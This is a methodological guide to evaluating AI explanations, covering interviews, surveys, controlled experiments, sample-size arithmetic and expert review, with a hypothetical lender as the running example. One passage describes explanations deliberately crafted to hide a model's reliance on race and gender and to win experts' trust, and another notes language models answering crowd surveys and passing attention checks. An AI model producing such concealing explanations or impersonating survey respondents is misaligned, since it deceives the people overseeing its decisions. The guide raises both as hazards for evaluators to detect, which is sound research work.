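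Questions should not suggest their own answers. Rollwagen and colleagues quote a moderator who asked, "Did the explanations help to improve trust in the AI as well?" The participant answered "Yes", and the researchers present this as direct confirmation that explanations build trust. This is weak evidence because the moderator supplied the idea and agreeing was easy. Asking "How did you decide about this suggestion?" would have shown whether the participant mentioned the explanation unprompted.

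To analyse the transcripts, researchers label each relevant passage with a code from a shared list, such as "trust" or "missing feature". At least two people should code the same passages independently, because one person may find what they hoped to find. In the hospital study, four researchers did this and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Their minimum was 0.67, but their first attempts scored between 0.44 and 0.62, and revising the code definitions didn't help. They then worked through passages together and simplified the list, and at least two of them coded each remaining interview. Their counts of positive and negative comments are therefore only a rough guide.

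The usual rule is to stop when new interviews no longer produce new codes. Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006), in *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*, reviewed 60 interviews from a health study and found that nearly all the themes had appeared within the first twelve, and the main ones within six. Their participants had a lot in common. The lender should apply the rule to officers and applicants separately, since applicants may still raise new points after officers have stopped doing so.

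### Misread displays and missing information

Ratings can show that an explanation has failed without showing how. The hospital tool drew its forecast as a line inside a shaded band, which was wider on days when the forecast was less certain. With the band, participants' average confidence in their decisions fell from 5.00 to 3.94 out of 7. Judging by the ratings alone, this could be a success, because people who learn that a forecast is uncertain ought to be less confident.

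The think-aloud recordings suggested a different cause. When asked for the most uncertain day, participants looked for the day when the band was highest instead of the day when it was widest. Some confused the band with the forecast. A note explaining how to read the display did not fix the problem. Answers to the test questions confirmed the difficulty. On a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly named days, participants averaged 0.94 for finding the days that needed action, but only 0.38 and 0.31 on the two questions about uncertainty. The lender would face the same risk if it drew a band around each default estimate.

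Interviews also raised points that no one had thought to include in a questionnaire. Nine of the 16 participants wanted to know why the forecast singled out particular days, which the tool didn't explain. Others wanted it to account for colleagues' wishes or qualifications. One participant asked what to do about an uncertain forecast. The designers would not have learned from a low usefulness score that they should add a recommendation, such as planning an extra nurse for uncertain days.

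Three participants had not noticed the explanations of the suggested shift changes, but they could still have rated those explanations in a survey. A question such as "What reason did the system give?" would have identified these participants.

### Why a high rating can mislead

An explanation can earn trust without containing any information. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) gave 30 people a prototype that recommended meals. Some saw no explanation, some saw a real one, and some saw a placebo, which contained no information. Trust ratings were similar for placebos and real explanations. With about ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, so it doesn't show that the two are equally convincing. The result is still a reason to compare real explanations with placebos as well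 as with no explanation. If officers at the lender trust the model more once they have an explanation, the increase may come from being given a reason, whatever its content.

Explanations don't reliably raise trust. Rong and colleagues surveyed 97 papers on user studies and list 31 that measured trust, of which roughly half found a positive effect. An increase in trust is good only when people trusted the system less than it deserved.

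People also overestimate how much they have understood. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, gave non-technical users SHAP explanations of individual predictions, 40 in moderated sessions and 107 online. Users rated their understanding lower after the researchers tested them on how the model worked. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, in which an explanation seems clear until someone has to use it. A survey can allow for the illusion by having officers rate their understanding, predict how the model would treat a few new applicants, and then rate their understanding again. The second rating is better to report than the first, and the predictions are more informative than either rating.

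A misleading explanation can get particularly high trust ratings. In *"How do I fool you?"* (2020), Lakkaraju and Bastani built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, which their participants regarded as unacceptable. They produced explanations that closely matched the model's outputs but instead mentioned acceptable features correlated with race and gender. Domain experts who saw these explanations were far more willing to trust the model. At the lender, an explanation that cited "length of time at current address" could similarly conceal a model that penalised immigrants. Officers would have no reason to rate it poorly, so the lender has to test faithfulness by other means.

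The wording of a questionnaire can inflate scores too. All eight statements in the Explanation Satisfaction Scale are favourable, so someone who agrees with everything out of habit or haste gets the top score. Adding an unfavourable statement would help identify these people, but the one Hoffman and colleagues tried confused their respondents. The lender could instead add a plainly false statement, such as "The explanation listed the applicant's hobbies."

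Politeness has a similar effect, especially face to face. The team that interviewed the hospital staff had also built the tool, and few people enjoy criticising a product in front of its makers. Politeness matters less when participants rate two versions of a tool, because it raises both scores and largely cancels out in the difference, but praise in an interview has no such comparison to correct it. The lender should have someone outside the development team ask the questions, and should avoid telling officers which version is new.

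In online surveys, the answers may not come from people. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that between 33% and 46% of crowd workers used a language model for a text summarisation task. The share may be lower when workers only have to tick boxes, but attention checks no longer work well. Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built an automated respondent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. Comprehension questions don't help either, since a language model can read a feature attribution and identify the top factor. The lender can avoid most of this by surveying its own officers in person. A researcher who needs hundreds of strangers can't do that, and should be suspicious of long, fluent answers to open questions.

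### Liking an explanation and doing better with it

Two studies from 2026 recorded both what people thought of explanations and what they did with them. In one, a hospital study, each participant reviewed six suggested shift changes without explanations and six with them. The explanations were a few words long, such as "reduction of overstaffing". In the interviews, 11 participants called them meaningful or useful, and several said the explanations made them more willing to follow the advice. Of 49 comments about explanations, the researchers coded 32 as positive and four as negative.

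The other measures hardly changed. Participants accepted an average of 4.44 suggestions without explanations and 4.50 with them, so people who said that explanations made them more willing to act did not, on average, act differently. Their confidence was 5.69 out of 7 without explanations and 5.75 with them, and their trust ratings were 5.35 and 5.32.

With 16 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect. It also does not show whether explanations improved decisions, because the researchers counted how many suggestions people accepted but did not check whether they were right to accept them. With explanations, people could have accepted the same number of suggestions but chosen better ones.

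Rollwagen and colleagues go further and suggest that the explanations worked like placebos, reassuring people who then checked less. Eye tracking showed that when explanations were present, participants spent a smaller share of their time looking at the shift plan and a larger share looking at the advice. But the advice area then had more text in it, and the time needed to read it could produce the same result. The recordings are consistent with the placebo account but give little reason to prefer it to this simpler one.

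Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, studied self-explanations. They had the language model GPT-5 solve problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge and set out its reasoning in six formats. They kept only the problems it answered correctly in all six, and planted one error in some of the explanations. Fifty students looked for errors, rated how easy each format was to understand, and chose an overall favourite.

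| Format | Overall favourite | False alarms on correct texts | Planted error located | Ease of understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.12 |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.62 |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.28 |
| A general template, then filled in | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.08 |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.61 |
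| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.66 |

The favourite format, a plan followed by its execution, was one of the worst for locating errors. Lim and colleagues conclude that preference and performance diverge, but several of the differences are small. For example, the favourite beat plain reasoning by 13 votes to 11. Each student judged only one text per format for errors, so each false-alarm rate is based on about two dozen judgements. The rates of 7.7% and 20.8% could be 2 out of 26 and 5 out of 24. The gap between 95.5% and 57.1% in locating errors is much harder to attribute to chance.

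Students' opinions were more accurate when the question was more specific. The largest group (16 of 50) said plain reasoning was the format that made errors easiest to detect, and it had the best results. The largest group said the series of smaller problems made errors easiest to locate, and it came second on that measure. But the plan and its execution got the most votes (16) for confidence in decisions, although students who used it missed the location of more than 40% of the planted errors. If the lender can only run a survey, it should ask officers which explanation made a wrong warning easiest to spot. Asking which explanation they like or feel confident with is less likely to identify the right one. People's ratings match their measured understanding more closely in some studies than in others, and confidence can rise when accuracy does not.

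### Questions that only the person can answer

Self-report is the right measure when the aim is to learn how people feel. Only the officers can say whether a screen full of charts is tiring to use all day, and only a declined applicant can say whether the refusal letter felt respectful. The value calculations for decisions don't include these feelings.

The evidence on explanations and fairness is discouraging. Rong and colleagues found that explanations had no positive effect on how fair people thought a system was, but Rollwagen and colleagues cite research in which explanations made systems seem fairer even when they were unfair. Both can be true, since the effect may depend on the setting. A lender that wants to know whether applicants feel fairly treated still has to ask them.

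Surveys and interviews should cover more than what people think of an explanation. An applicant may find a refusal letter courteous and clear but not realise that they can appeal, or that the salary in the file is wrong. An interviewer can find this out by asking "What will you do now?", whereas a fairness rating would only show that the applicant was content.

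## Experiments: measuring what people do with an explanation

An officer at the hypothetical lender can sincerely tell an interviewer that an explanation is clear and still approve the wrong loans. An experiment records which loans officers approve. The researcher decides at random who sees which explanation, gives everyone comparable cases and compares the results. If the groups' results differ by more than chance would explain, the explanations are the likely cause.

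### Choosing the task

Most experiments on explanations use one of three tasks: forward simulation, error detection or an assisted decision.

In forward simulation, the lender could show officers 20 applications with the model's flags and feature attributions, then give them 20 new applications and ask which ones the model will flag. The lender must hide the new flags and any explanation that reveals them, such as a paragraph ending "so this applicant is high-risk". The model flags 30% of applications, so an officer who always answered "no flag" would score 70%. Officers must score higher than that to show that they have learned something about the model.

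Engineers and auditors need to understand a model's reasoning, but that understanding doesn't necessarily change decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Martens and colleagues (2025) that turned SHAP scores into short stories. People understood the model's reasoning much better with the stories, but the stories didn't change how often they agreed with its decisions.

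In error detection, participants see the AI's output and say whether it is right. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used this task with questions from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. They recruited high-school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problem. People who can solve the problem don't need the explanation, so their answers reveal little about it. The task's weakness is that it tells participants to look for errors, which a busy loan officer may not do. Noticing an error is also easier than knowing the right answer.

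In an assisted decision, participants do the actual job with the model's help. This comes closest of the three to measuring usefulness, but the result also depends on the participants' skill and the model's accuracy, so the researcher needs comparison groups to separate the effect of the explanation from these.

### Participants and comparison conditions

Members of the public may be suitable participants for a forward simulation study of a simple model. A lender studying lending decisions needs to test loan officers, because an explanation that helps a layperson read a loan file may only repeat what an officer already knows. The section on expert review covers the further problems of testing professionals in their own work.

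A full experiment at the hypothetical lender would have five conditions:

| Condition | What the officer sees | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | The file | Shows whether the model helps at all |
| Output only | The file and the flag | Baseline for judging the explanation |
| Placebo | The flag and a sentence with no information about the model | Shows the effect of being given any reason |
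| Confidence figure | The flag and the model's probability of being right | Shows whether one number would do as well |
| Explanation | The flag and a feature attribution | The condition under test |

Many claims about explanations have rested on comparing people who get an AI prediction and an explanation with people who get neither. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020), people decided more accurately with a prediction and an explanation than on their own, but they did about as well with the prediction alone. The researchers note that without the group that saw only the prediction, they would have credited the explanations with an improvement that came from the predictions.

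If the lender can run only two groups, they should be the output-only group and the explanation group. The confidence figure is the best third choice because it takes almost no work to display, and if a percentage works just as well as an explanation, the lender doesn't need to maintain an explanation method. The placebo matters most when explanations change behaviour and someone wants to know why.

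A computer should assign officers to groups at random. If branch managers choose the groups, or officers volunteer, the explanation group may fill up with people who already like the model. All groups should judge the same applications, or random draws from the same pool. Otherwise one group may get easier cases.

### Wrong outputs, incentives and a plan made in advance

In 40 ordinary applications, the lender's model would be wrong about eight times, too few to tell how an officer handles its errors. Researchers therefore usually add cases that the AI gets wrong. The exam experiment used an even mix of right and wrong answers, because with a nearly perfect AI, people who trusted every answer would do well and every explanation would look good. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, set the share of wrong answers at 40%. For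 their visual puzzles, they selected ones the AI had actually got wrong and left its outputs unaltered. This is good practice because an invented error may be easier to spot than a real one.

Officers who notice the extra errors may become more suspicious of the AI than they would be at work. The lender can recalculate accuracy afterwards using the model's true error rate, but this doesn't correct for the change in officers' behaviour.

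Participants need an incentive to judge carefully, and it should match the job. Palod and colleagues paid a base of 3 dollars plus 25 cents for each correct judgement, so catching an error earned as much as accepting a right answer. At the lender, a default costs three times what a good loan earns, so a bonus scheme could add 10 cents for each approved loan that was repaid and deduct 30 cents for each that defaulted. Feedback should match the job too. Marusich and colleagues told people after every case whether they had been right, whereas a loan officer may wait years to find out. With immediate feedback, officers would learn the model's weaknesses far faster in the experiment than at work.

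Before collecting data, the researcher should file a preregistration, a dated document stating the predictions, the main measure, the number of participants and the rules for excluding answers. An experiment with five measures and four comparisons between groups involves 20 statistical tests. If explanations had no effect, an average of one test would still pass the usual 5% threshold for significance, and without a preregistration readers couldn't tell whether the researcher had predicted that result.

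### Agreement with correct outputs and error recovery

Accuracy alone doesn't show how people use the AI, so a report should split it into two rates. Agreement with correct outputs is the share of the system's right outputs that people accept. Error recovery is the share of its wrong outputs that people reject and replace with the right answer. When the only choices are yes and no, anyone who rejects a wrong output gets the right answer. With more options, people can reject a wrong answer and pick another wrong one, which avoids overreliance without recovering from the error.

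Suppose that explanations change officers' yes-or-no decisions at the hypothetical lender as follows:

| | Flag or no flag only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 85% | 95% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 50% | 70% |
| Error recovery | 50% | 30% |
| Accuracy if the AI is right 80% of the time | 78% | 82% |
| Accuracy if the AI is right 50% of the time | 67.5% | 62.5% |

With *p* for the share of outputs that are right, *a* for agreement with correct outputs and *r* for error recovery:

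accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *r*

If the AI is right 80% of the time, people's accuracy without explanations is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.78. Explanations add 10 percentage points when the AI is right and subtract 20 when it is wrong, which raises accuracy to 0.82. They would lower accuracy if the AI were right less than two thirds of the time. Two research teams could therefore give the same explanations to people who behave identically and reach opposite conclusions, because one team included more wrong outputs.

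The lender's model has both of the accuracy rates in the table. In every 100 applications, it correctly flags 15 applicants who would default and correctly leaves unflagged 65 who would repay, so its overall accuracy is 80%. But it flags 30 applicants in total, so its accuracy on that group is only 50%. If officers' acceptance rates were the same for flagged and unflagged applicants, explanations would raise accuracy across all applications but lower it on the flagged ones.

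Even then, the lender might want to keep them. On 30 flagged applications, the officers would wrongly refuse three more good borrowers, who would have earned the lender 3, and avoid 1.5 defaults, which would have cost it 4.5. Earnings would rise even though accuracy would fall. The lender needs both rates to weigh these results.

A rise in both acceptance rates may also mean only that people have become more willing to accept outputs. Signal detection theory separates this willingness from the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, which it measures as d′. In the example, d′ is 1.04 without explanations and 1.12 with them, so nearly all of the change would come from officers accepting more outputs, with little improvement in their judgement of which to accept.

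An officer who agrees with the model may not have relied on it, because they may have reached the same conclusion independently. To separate agreement from reliance, a researcher can ask for an answer before showing the output and again afterwards. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) did this with trivia experts in *AI, Take the Wheel*, which let them count how often teams gave up a right answer for a wrong one. But answering first makes people think for themselves. Warren and colleagues describe it as a known technique for getting people to engage with the evidence, so officers who answer first in an experiment may rely on the model less than officers who see its flag straight away.

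### How many participants

The number of participants depends on how much people's scores vary and on how small a gain the lender wants to detect. Suppose that officers' accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, and that the lender wants an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of 0.05, or five percentage points. This chance is called the power of the study. For two equal groups and the usual 5% significance level:

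people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 142

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. To detect a gain half as large, the lender would need four times as many people, about 565 per group. With 20 per group, which is common in published experiments, it could reliably detect only gains of about 13 points or more.

It is tempting to make up for a shortage of people with more cases. A lender with 24 officers might split them into two groups, have each officer judge 40 applications and report 960 decisions. But some officers are better than others, and some approve more readily, so two decisions by the same officer resemble each other more than two decisions by different officers. A statistic called the intraclass correlation measures this resemblance. Suppose it is only 0.05. Each decision then carries less new information than the one before, and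 the total has to be divided by the design effect:

1 + (40 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.95

960 ÷ 2.95 ≈ 325

The lender's 960 decisions are equivalent to about 325 independent ones. With accuracy near 80%, the lender could reliably detect a difference between the groups of about 12 percentage points. Treating all 960 decisions as independent would wrongly put that figure at 7 points. Adding more cases per officer would help less and less, because at this correlation even thousands of decisions by one officer provide no more information than 20 independent ones.

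The lender would do better to have each of the 24 officers judge 20 applications with explanations and 20 without. Comparing each officer's results across the two conditions removes the differences between officers, and the lender could then detect a gain of about 7 points, assuming that explanations help every officer equally. Detecting a gain of 5 points would take about 48 officers. Officers may learn something about the model from the explanations and keep using what they learned once the explanations are gone, which would make the two conditions look more alike than they are. Half the officers should start with explanations and half without, so that the lender can at least see whether the order matters.

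The applications are a sample too. If only four applications have wrong flags and one of those contains an obvious mistake, a quarter of the error-recovery score depends on that one application. The lender should use many different applications, and its analysis should account for differences between applications as well as between officers.

### Puzzles and law-school questions

The three experiments by Cohen and colleagues show how much the result can depend on the task. Two used RAVEN puzzles, grids of shapes in which participants choose the missing panel from eight options. The third used four-option questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test.

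In the first puzzle experiment, participants answered three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after also seeing an explanation, which was either a paragraph written by a language model or a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer and was 48.8% with the explanation. The explanation didn't improve accuracy, yet people's confidence rose only after they saw it. Some of that rise could come from looking at the same puzzle for a third time. A group that took a third look without an explanation would have shown whether it did.

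People were much more likely to adopt the AI's answer when they had been unsure of their own. Participants who rated their confidence in their initial answer 1 out of 5 adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for those who rated it 5. The type of explanation made no detectable difference to this pattern.

In the second puzzle experiment, separate groups of 20 people received different kinds of support. One group saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw a written explanation, a heatmap, or the probability the AI assigned to each of the eight options. Each person solved ten puzzles, and the AI was wrong on four of them. Error recovery was lowest with written explanations, at 16.2% (13 of 80 decisions), and highest with probabilities, at 37.5% (30 of 80). The differences in recovery fell just short of significance (p = .055), and no form of support led to significantly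 higher accuracy than the AI's answer alone.

Cohen and colleagues also chose ten puzzles separately for each condition and used a different model in each. The written explanations and their answers came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general language model, while the probabilities and their answers came from DCNet, a network that solves this type of puzzle. The people who saw probabilities may therefore have done better because DCNet's mistakes were easier to correct, or because they were given easier puzzles.

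On the LSAT questions, written explanations did best by a wide margin:

| Support on the LSAT questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% |
| With explanations by a language model | 72.5% |
| With explanations by human experts | 55.5% |
| With probabilities | 47.0% |
| AI alone | 60% |

Accuracy was 24 points higher than when people saw only the AI's answer, a significant difference even with 20 people per group. The gain can't have come only from following the AI more, because that would have taken people to 60% at most. To reach 72.5%, they had to correct at least 31% of the AI's wrong answers, even if they accepted every right one. This calculation is safer than the paper's own test of error recovery, which has the same test statistic as the test of accuracy (22.30). Two different measures would hardly ever produce identical values, so one of them is probably a copying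 error.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems, whereas on visual puzzles people have to translate the words back into shapes. That may be part of the reason, but the experts' explanations were also in words and were followed by much lower accuracy. The prompt may also have mattered. According to the appendix, it asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on every answer choice, not just to defend the one it had picked. Participants who read a sentence or two about each option could use them to overrule the AI. Probabilities were little help for this, because the language model usually gave its answer a very high probability whether or not it was right.

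In the April 2026 version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues described a "persuasion paradox" and concluded that written explanations can increase people's confidence and reliance without improving their performance, and sometimes make it worse. The abstract of the August revision is more restrained. It reports that explanations did not improve accuracy on the puzzles beyond the AI's answer alone, calls the advantage of probabilities descriptive, and puts more emphasis on the difference between tasks.

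The revision fits the data better. The finding of fewer recovered errors (p = .055, with different puzzles in each group) is weak evidence that explanations do harm. It is no stronger as evidence that they make no difference, because groups of 20 could easily miss an effect of ten points in either direction. The revised appendix also clarifies that no group of participants worked under "selective automation", a rule that accepts the AI's answer when its top choice leads the runner-up by more than 10 percentage points and otherwise keeps the person's. The April version presented this rule as the most accurate approach to the puzzles, but Cohen and colleagues calculated its score afterwards from the answers of the 20 people who had seen probabilities. People who knew that only the hard cases would reach them might answer differently.

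### Explanations that argue for the answer

In their exam experiment, Palod and colleagues assigned 25 people to each of five displays: the answer alone, the full reasoning text of the language model DeepSeek R1, a summary of that text, an argument for the answer written afterwards by another model, and a text with arguments for and against the answer.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
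|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that reasoning texts and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only the two-sided text helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The summary also helped, since it raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. The full reasoning text raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and didn't change acceptance of wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of both.

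The results on the study's main measure, "false trust", were in the same direction. False trust is the share of wrong answers among those that participants judged to be right. It was 47.3% for people who saw only the answer and lower with every type of explanation (40.9% to 43.9%). According to the paper's introduction, however, reasoning texts and one-sided arguments significantly increased it.

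The experiment is also small. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the two-sided text's 7-point advantage over the answer alone is about one standard error, and the main text reports no significance tests. This experiment doesn't establish that the two-sided text works, though the idea is promising and the LSAT result is compatible with it.

Participants' ratings were a poor guide to how well the explanations helped them make correct judgements. They rated the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, although a different model had written it after the AI answered. They rated the full reasoning text helpful in only 56.5% of cases, but people who saw it judged correctly slightly more often.

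Marusich and colleagues ran a larger and better-controlled experiment on persuasion. They asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone in an old census earned more than a certain income. GPT-4o also predicted each case and was right about two thirds to three quarters of the time. One group saw only GPT-4o's prediction. The other three groups also saw an explanation, which was neutral for one group, persuasive for another and extremely persuasive for the third. The explanations appeared word by word, as in a chatbot.

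Marusich and colleagues predicted in their preregistration that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more and decide less accurately. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .44). Reliance on the AI differed significantly (p = .03), but not as predicted. Neutral explanations increased it most clearly, and the effect seemed to fade when the wording became extreme, perhaps because people found the exaggeration suspicious.

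More reliance with unchanged accuracy is what the two-thirds example suggests for an AI with about this accuracy. Marusich and colleagues looked at right and wrong predictions separately and found that much of the extra reliance was on the wrong ones. They had not preregistered this analysis and call it exploratory. With 80 people per type of explanation, the experiment could have missed a five-point gain in accuracy. Since there was no placebo, the extra reliance may have come from the presence of a text rather than its content.

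### Experts who could overrule the AI

The trivia experiment by Gor and colleagues had much better results. Twenty-three experienced quiz players formed nine teams and chose AI teammates from a pool of 16 systems. For each question in the collaborative rounds, a team agreed on an answer, looked at the answers, confidence figures and explanations from two AI systems, and then gave a final answer. Gor and colleagues recorded 1,440 decisions about whether to adopt an AI system's answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. A randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time.

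Teams rarely gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Gor and colleagues put this kind of overreliance at 1.7%, and failure to adopt an available right answer at 3.9%. But when one of the AI systems repeated the team's own mistake, the failure rate rose to 64.5%.

None of this shows that the explanations helped, because every team saw them on every question. A trivia expert who coded recordings of the games found that teams mostly changed their answers because the two AI systems agreed (54.8% of decisions) or because of their own knowledge (35.0%). They cited an explanation in only 4.4%. Teams switched away from wrong answers more often when explanations referred to specific clues in the question, but an AI that quotes the right clue may also be more likely to have the right answer. The 1,440 decisions also came from only nine teams, so they contain far less information than 1,440 independent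 decisions would.

Teams tended to choose explanations with quotations and with wording close to the question. Signs that the AI had understood the question and reasoned coherently, as rated by a language model, predicted whether it was right better than those features did. Tying claims to evidence in the question was the only feature that ranked high both in attracting teams and in predicting a right answer.

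The fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues tested the value of evidence more directly. Each participant judged eight claims with either an explanation of the AI's verdict, an explanation of its uncertainty, or the control text. The AI's certainty and correctness varied from claim to claim, and participants could always open the two documents behind its verdict. They named those documents as the most useful source of information, with or without an explanation and whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less often when they had an explanation, but turned to them when it seemed flawed.

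For the lender, this suggests recording whether officers open the payslip. An explanation that lets officers skip the file saves time, but it can also lead them to miss the model's errors. Links to evidence may also reduce overreliance for reasons other than the content of the sources. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which listing sources reduced overreliance, although participants opened a source only 22–28% of the time.

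All of these experiments used language models that newer ones have since surpassed. Marusich and colleagues generated explanations with more recent models, found them similar to the originals and don't expect very different results, but they didn't test them on people. Even with similar explanations, a more accurate AI would change the results, because an explanation that merely encourages people to accept the AI's answers raises average accuracy more when the AI is right more often. People would also get less practice at catching the errors that remain.

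### What the meta-analyses count

A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments, which helps when each is too small to be conclusive. The one most directly about explanations is by Schemmer and colleagues (2022). According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), it covered 44 studies from nine papers and found that explanations were more effective with text than with tables of data. Its main result, according to Marusich and colleagues, is that explanations often do not improve decisions beyond what the AI's predictions achieve alone. Studies from the same paper tend to share a model, a task and a pool of participants, so these 44 provide less varied evidence than 44 independent studies would. All of them also predate today's language models.

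*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is much larger, but it addresses a different question. MIT Sloan reports that its 370 effect sizes, each a single comparison of results, come from 106 experiments, though people sometimes cite it as a review of 370 studies. On average, people working with an AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the two working alone. Combinations did better where people alone outperformed the AI alone.

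*AutoAnalysis* (2026) updates this work with AI agents that search for new experiments, read them and extract the numbers. Its latest estimate is a larger shortfall of 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52). One possible reason is that newer AI systems are harder for the combination to beat. The agents do almost all of the work with very little human checking, so the exact figure deserves some caution, although the older estimate was also a shortfall.

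Both estimates compare a person working with an AI to the better of the two alone. The effect of an explanation is the difference between people who see only the AI's output and people who also see an explanation, so neither estimate shows that explanations make people worse. On the LSAT questions, for instance, people scored 48.5% without experts' explanations and 55.5% with them. Even if that gain was real, the combination would still count as a failure because the AI alone scored 60%.

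The shortfall raises the question of whether the lender's officers should overrule the flag at all, not whether they should see explanations. The trivia teams did beat their AI teammates, but the organisers had commissioned questions on which people and AI had different weaknesses. Loan officers who work from the same file as the model are less likely to have information that the model lacks.

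## Expert review and audits

The hypothetical lender has 24 loan officers, too few for a reliable test of a five-point gain in accuracy. It could more easily ask three senior credit analysts to read a hundred explanations and say what is wrong with them. What the lender learns depends on what exactly the experts do, because people use "expert review" for at least four activities:

| Activity | Reviewers | Question they can answer | Example at the hypothetical lender |
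|---|---|---|---|
| Checking against a list | Interface specialists | Is the explanation clear and complete? | Can a reader tell whether a factor raised or lowered the risk? |
| Rating the content | Subject experts | Do the reasons make sense? | Do three missed payments justify a flag? |
| Working with the explanation | Subject experts | Do experts decide better with it? | Do officers earn more per application? |
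| Auditing | People independent of the organisation | Are the organisation's claims true? | Does the model really ignore postcodes? |

Only reviews in which experts work with the explanation measure its usefulness directly. Other reviews are cheaper and can find faults earlier, but each misses some kinds of problems.

### Checking an explanation against a list

In addition to the satisfaction scale for users, Hoffman and colleagues wrote a goodness checklist for independent judges, who must not have built the system themselves. Its seven yes-or-no items cover mostly the same topics as the scale, such as whether the explanation is satisfying, detailed enough and clear about how accurate the system is.

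At the lender, three interface specialists could each go through the same ten screens alone, answer every item in writing, and note what on the screen led to each "no". They should compare answers only afterwards, or the others may adopt the most senior person's opinion. The notes are more useful than the number of "yes" answers, because a designer can learn what to fix from a note such as "the bars have no labels" but not from a score of five out of seven.

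Some items are hard for an outsider to answer. An interface specialist doesn't know how much detail a loan officer needs, and whether an explanation is "satisfying" depends on who reads it. The lender would probably get more consistent answers by adding items anyone can check, such as whether the screen shows how often flags are wrong.

None of the seven items measures whether the explanation is true, so a fluent, detailed account of the model could pass them all even if it were entirely invented.

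### Rating the content

Subject experts can directly judge the reasons an explanation gives. The lender should give its analysts written criteria, with an example of each score, and have them assess each question separately. They should check whether the stated salary matches the payslip, which is a matter of fact, and then make separate judgements about whether salary is a sensible reason for a flag and whether the explanation leaves out something important.

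Reviewers shouldn't know which method produced which explanation. *A joint convolutional-recurrent neural network with an attention mechanism* presents a model for finding bleeding in brain scans. Five neuroradiologists independently scored heatmaps from two methods on 2,500 image slices, without knowing which method had produced each one. The procedure was careful, but the four-point scale ran from "bad quality" to "excellent quality", and a radiologist could take quality to mean sharp edges, the right location or something else. The researchers averaged the five radiologists' scores, and an average near the middle of the scale can mean that everyone found a heatmap mediocre or that opinions were split.

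Reviewers may recognise an explanation method even when its name is hidden. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees, on a model that detects payment fraud. Every explanation showed the six highest-scored features in plain language, with the same format and colours. But LIME's most common feature appeared in 89.7% of its explanations, compared with 45.3% for TreeInterpreter's, so an attentive reviewer could have learned to recognise LIME.

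The sample must include cases that the model got wrong. In *PulmoX-Net*, which describes a model that classifies lung diseases, clinicians rated the plausibility of 100 heatmaps at an average of 4.39 out of 5, but all 100 came from X-rays that the model had classified correctly. The score therefore can't show whether a clinician would notice anything odd about the heatmap for a wrong diagnosis, which is when a warning would matter most.

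### Measuring agreement between experts

If experts disagree about which explanations are sound, the lender can't rely on any one of them. Suppose two analysts each judge the same 100 explanations:

| | Analyst B accepts | Analyst B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Analyst A accepts** | 80 | 9 |
| **Analyst A rejects** | 9 | 2 |

They agree on 82 explanations, which sounds good. But each of them accepts 89% of the explanations, so they would often agree even if they accepted and rejected at random. The chance that both accept is 0.89 × 0.89, the chance that both reject is 0.11 × 0.11, and together these come to 0.804. Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the analysts have achieved:

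kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.82 − 0.804) ÷ (1 − 0.804) ≈ 0.08

If the analysts had agreed on the same 82 explanations but accepted 41 and rejected 41, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.64.

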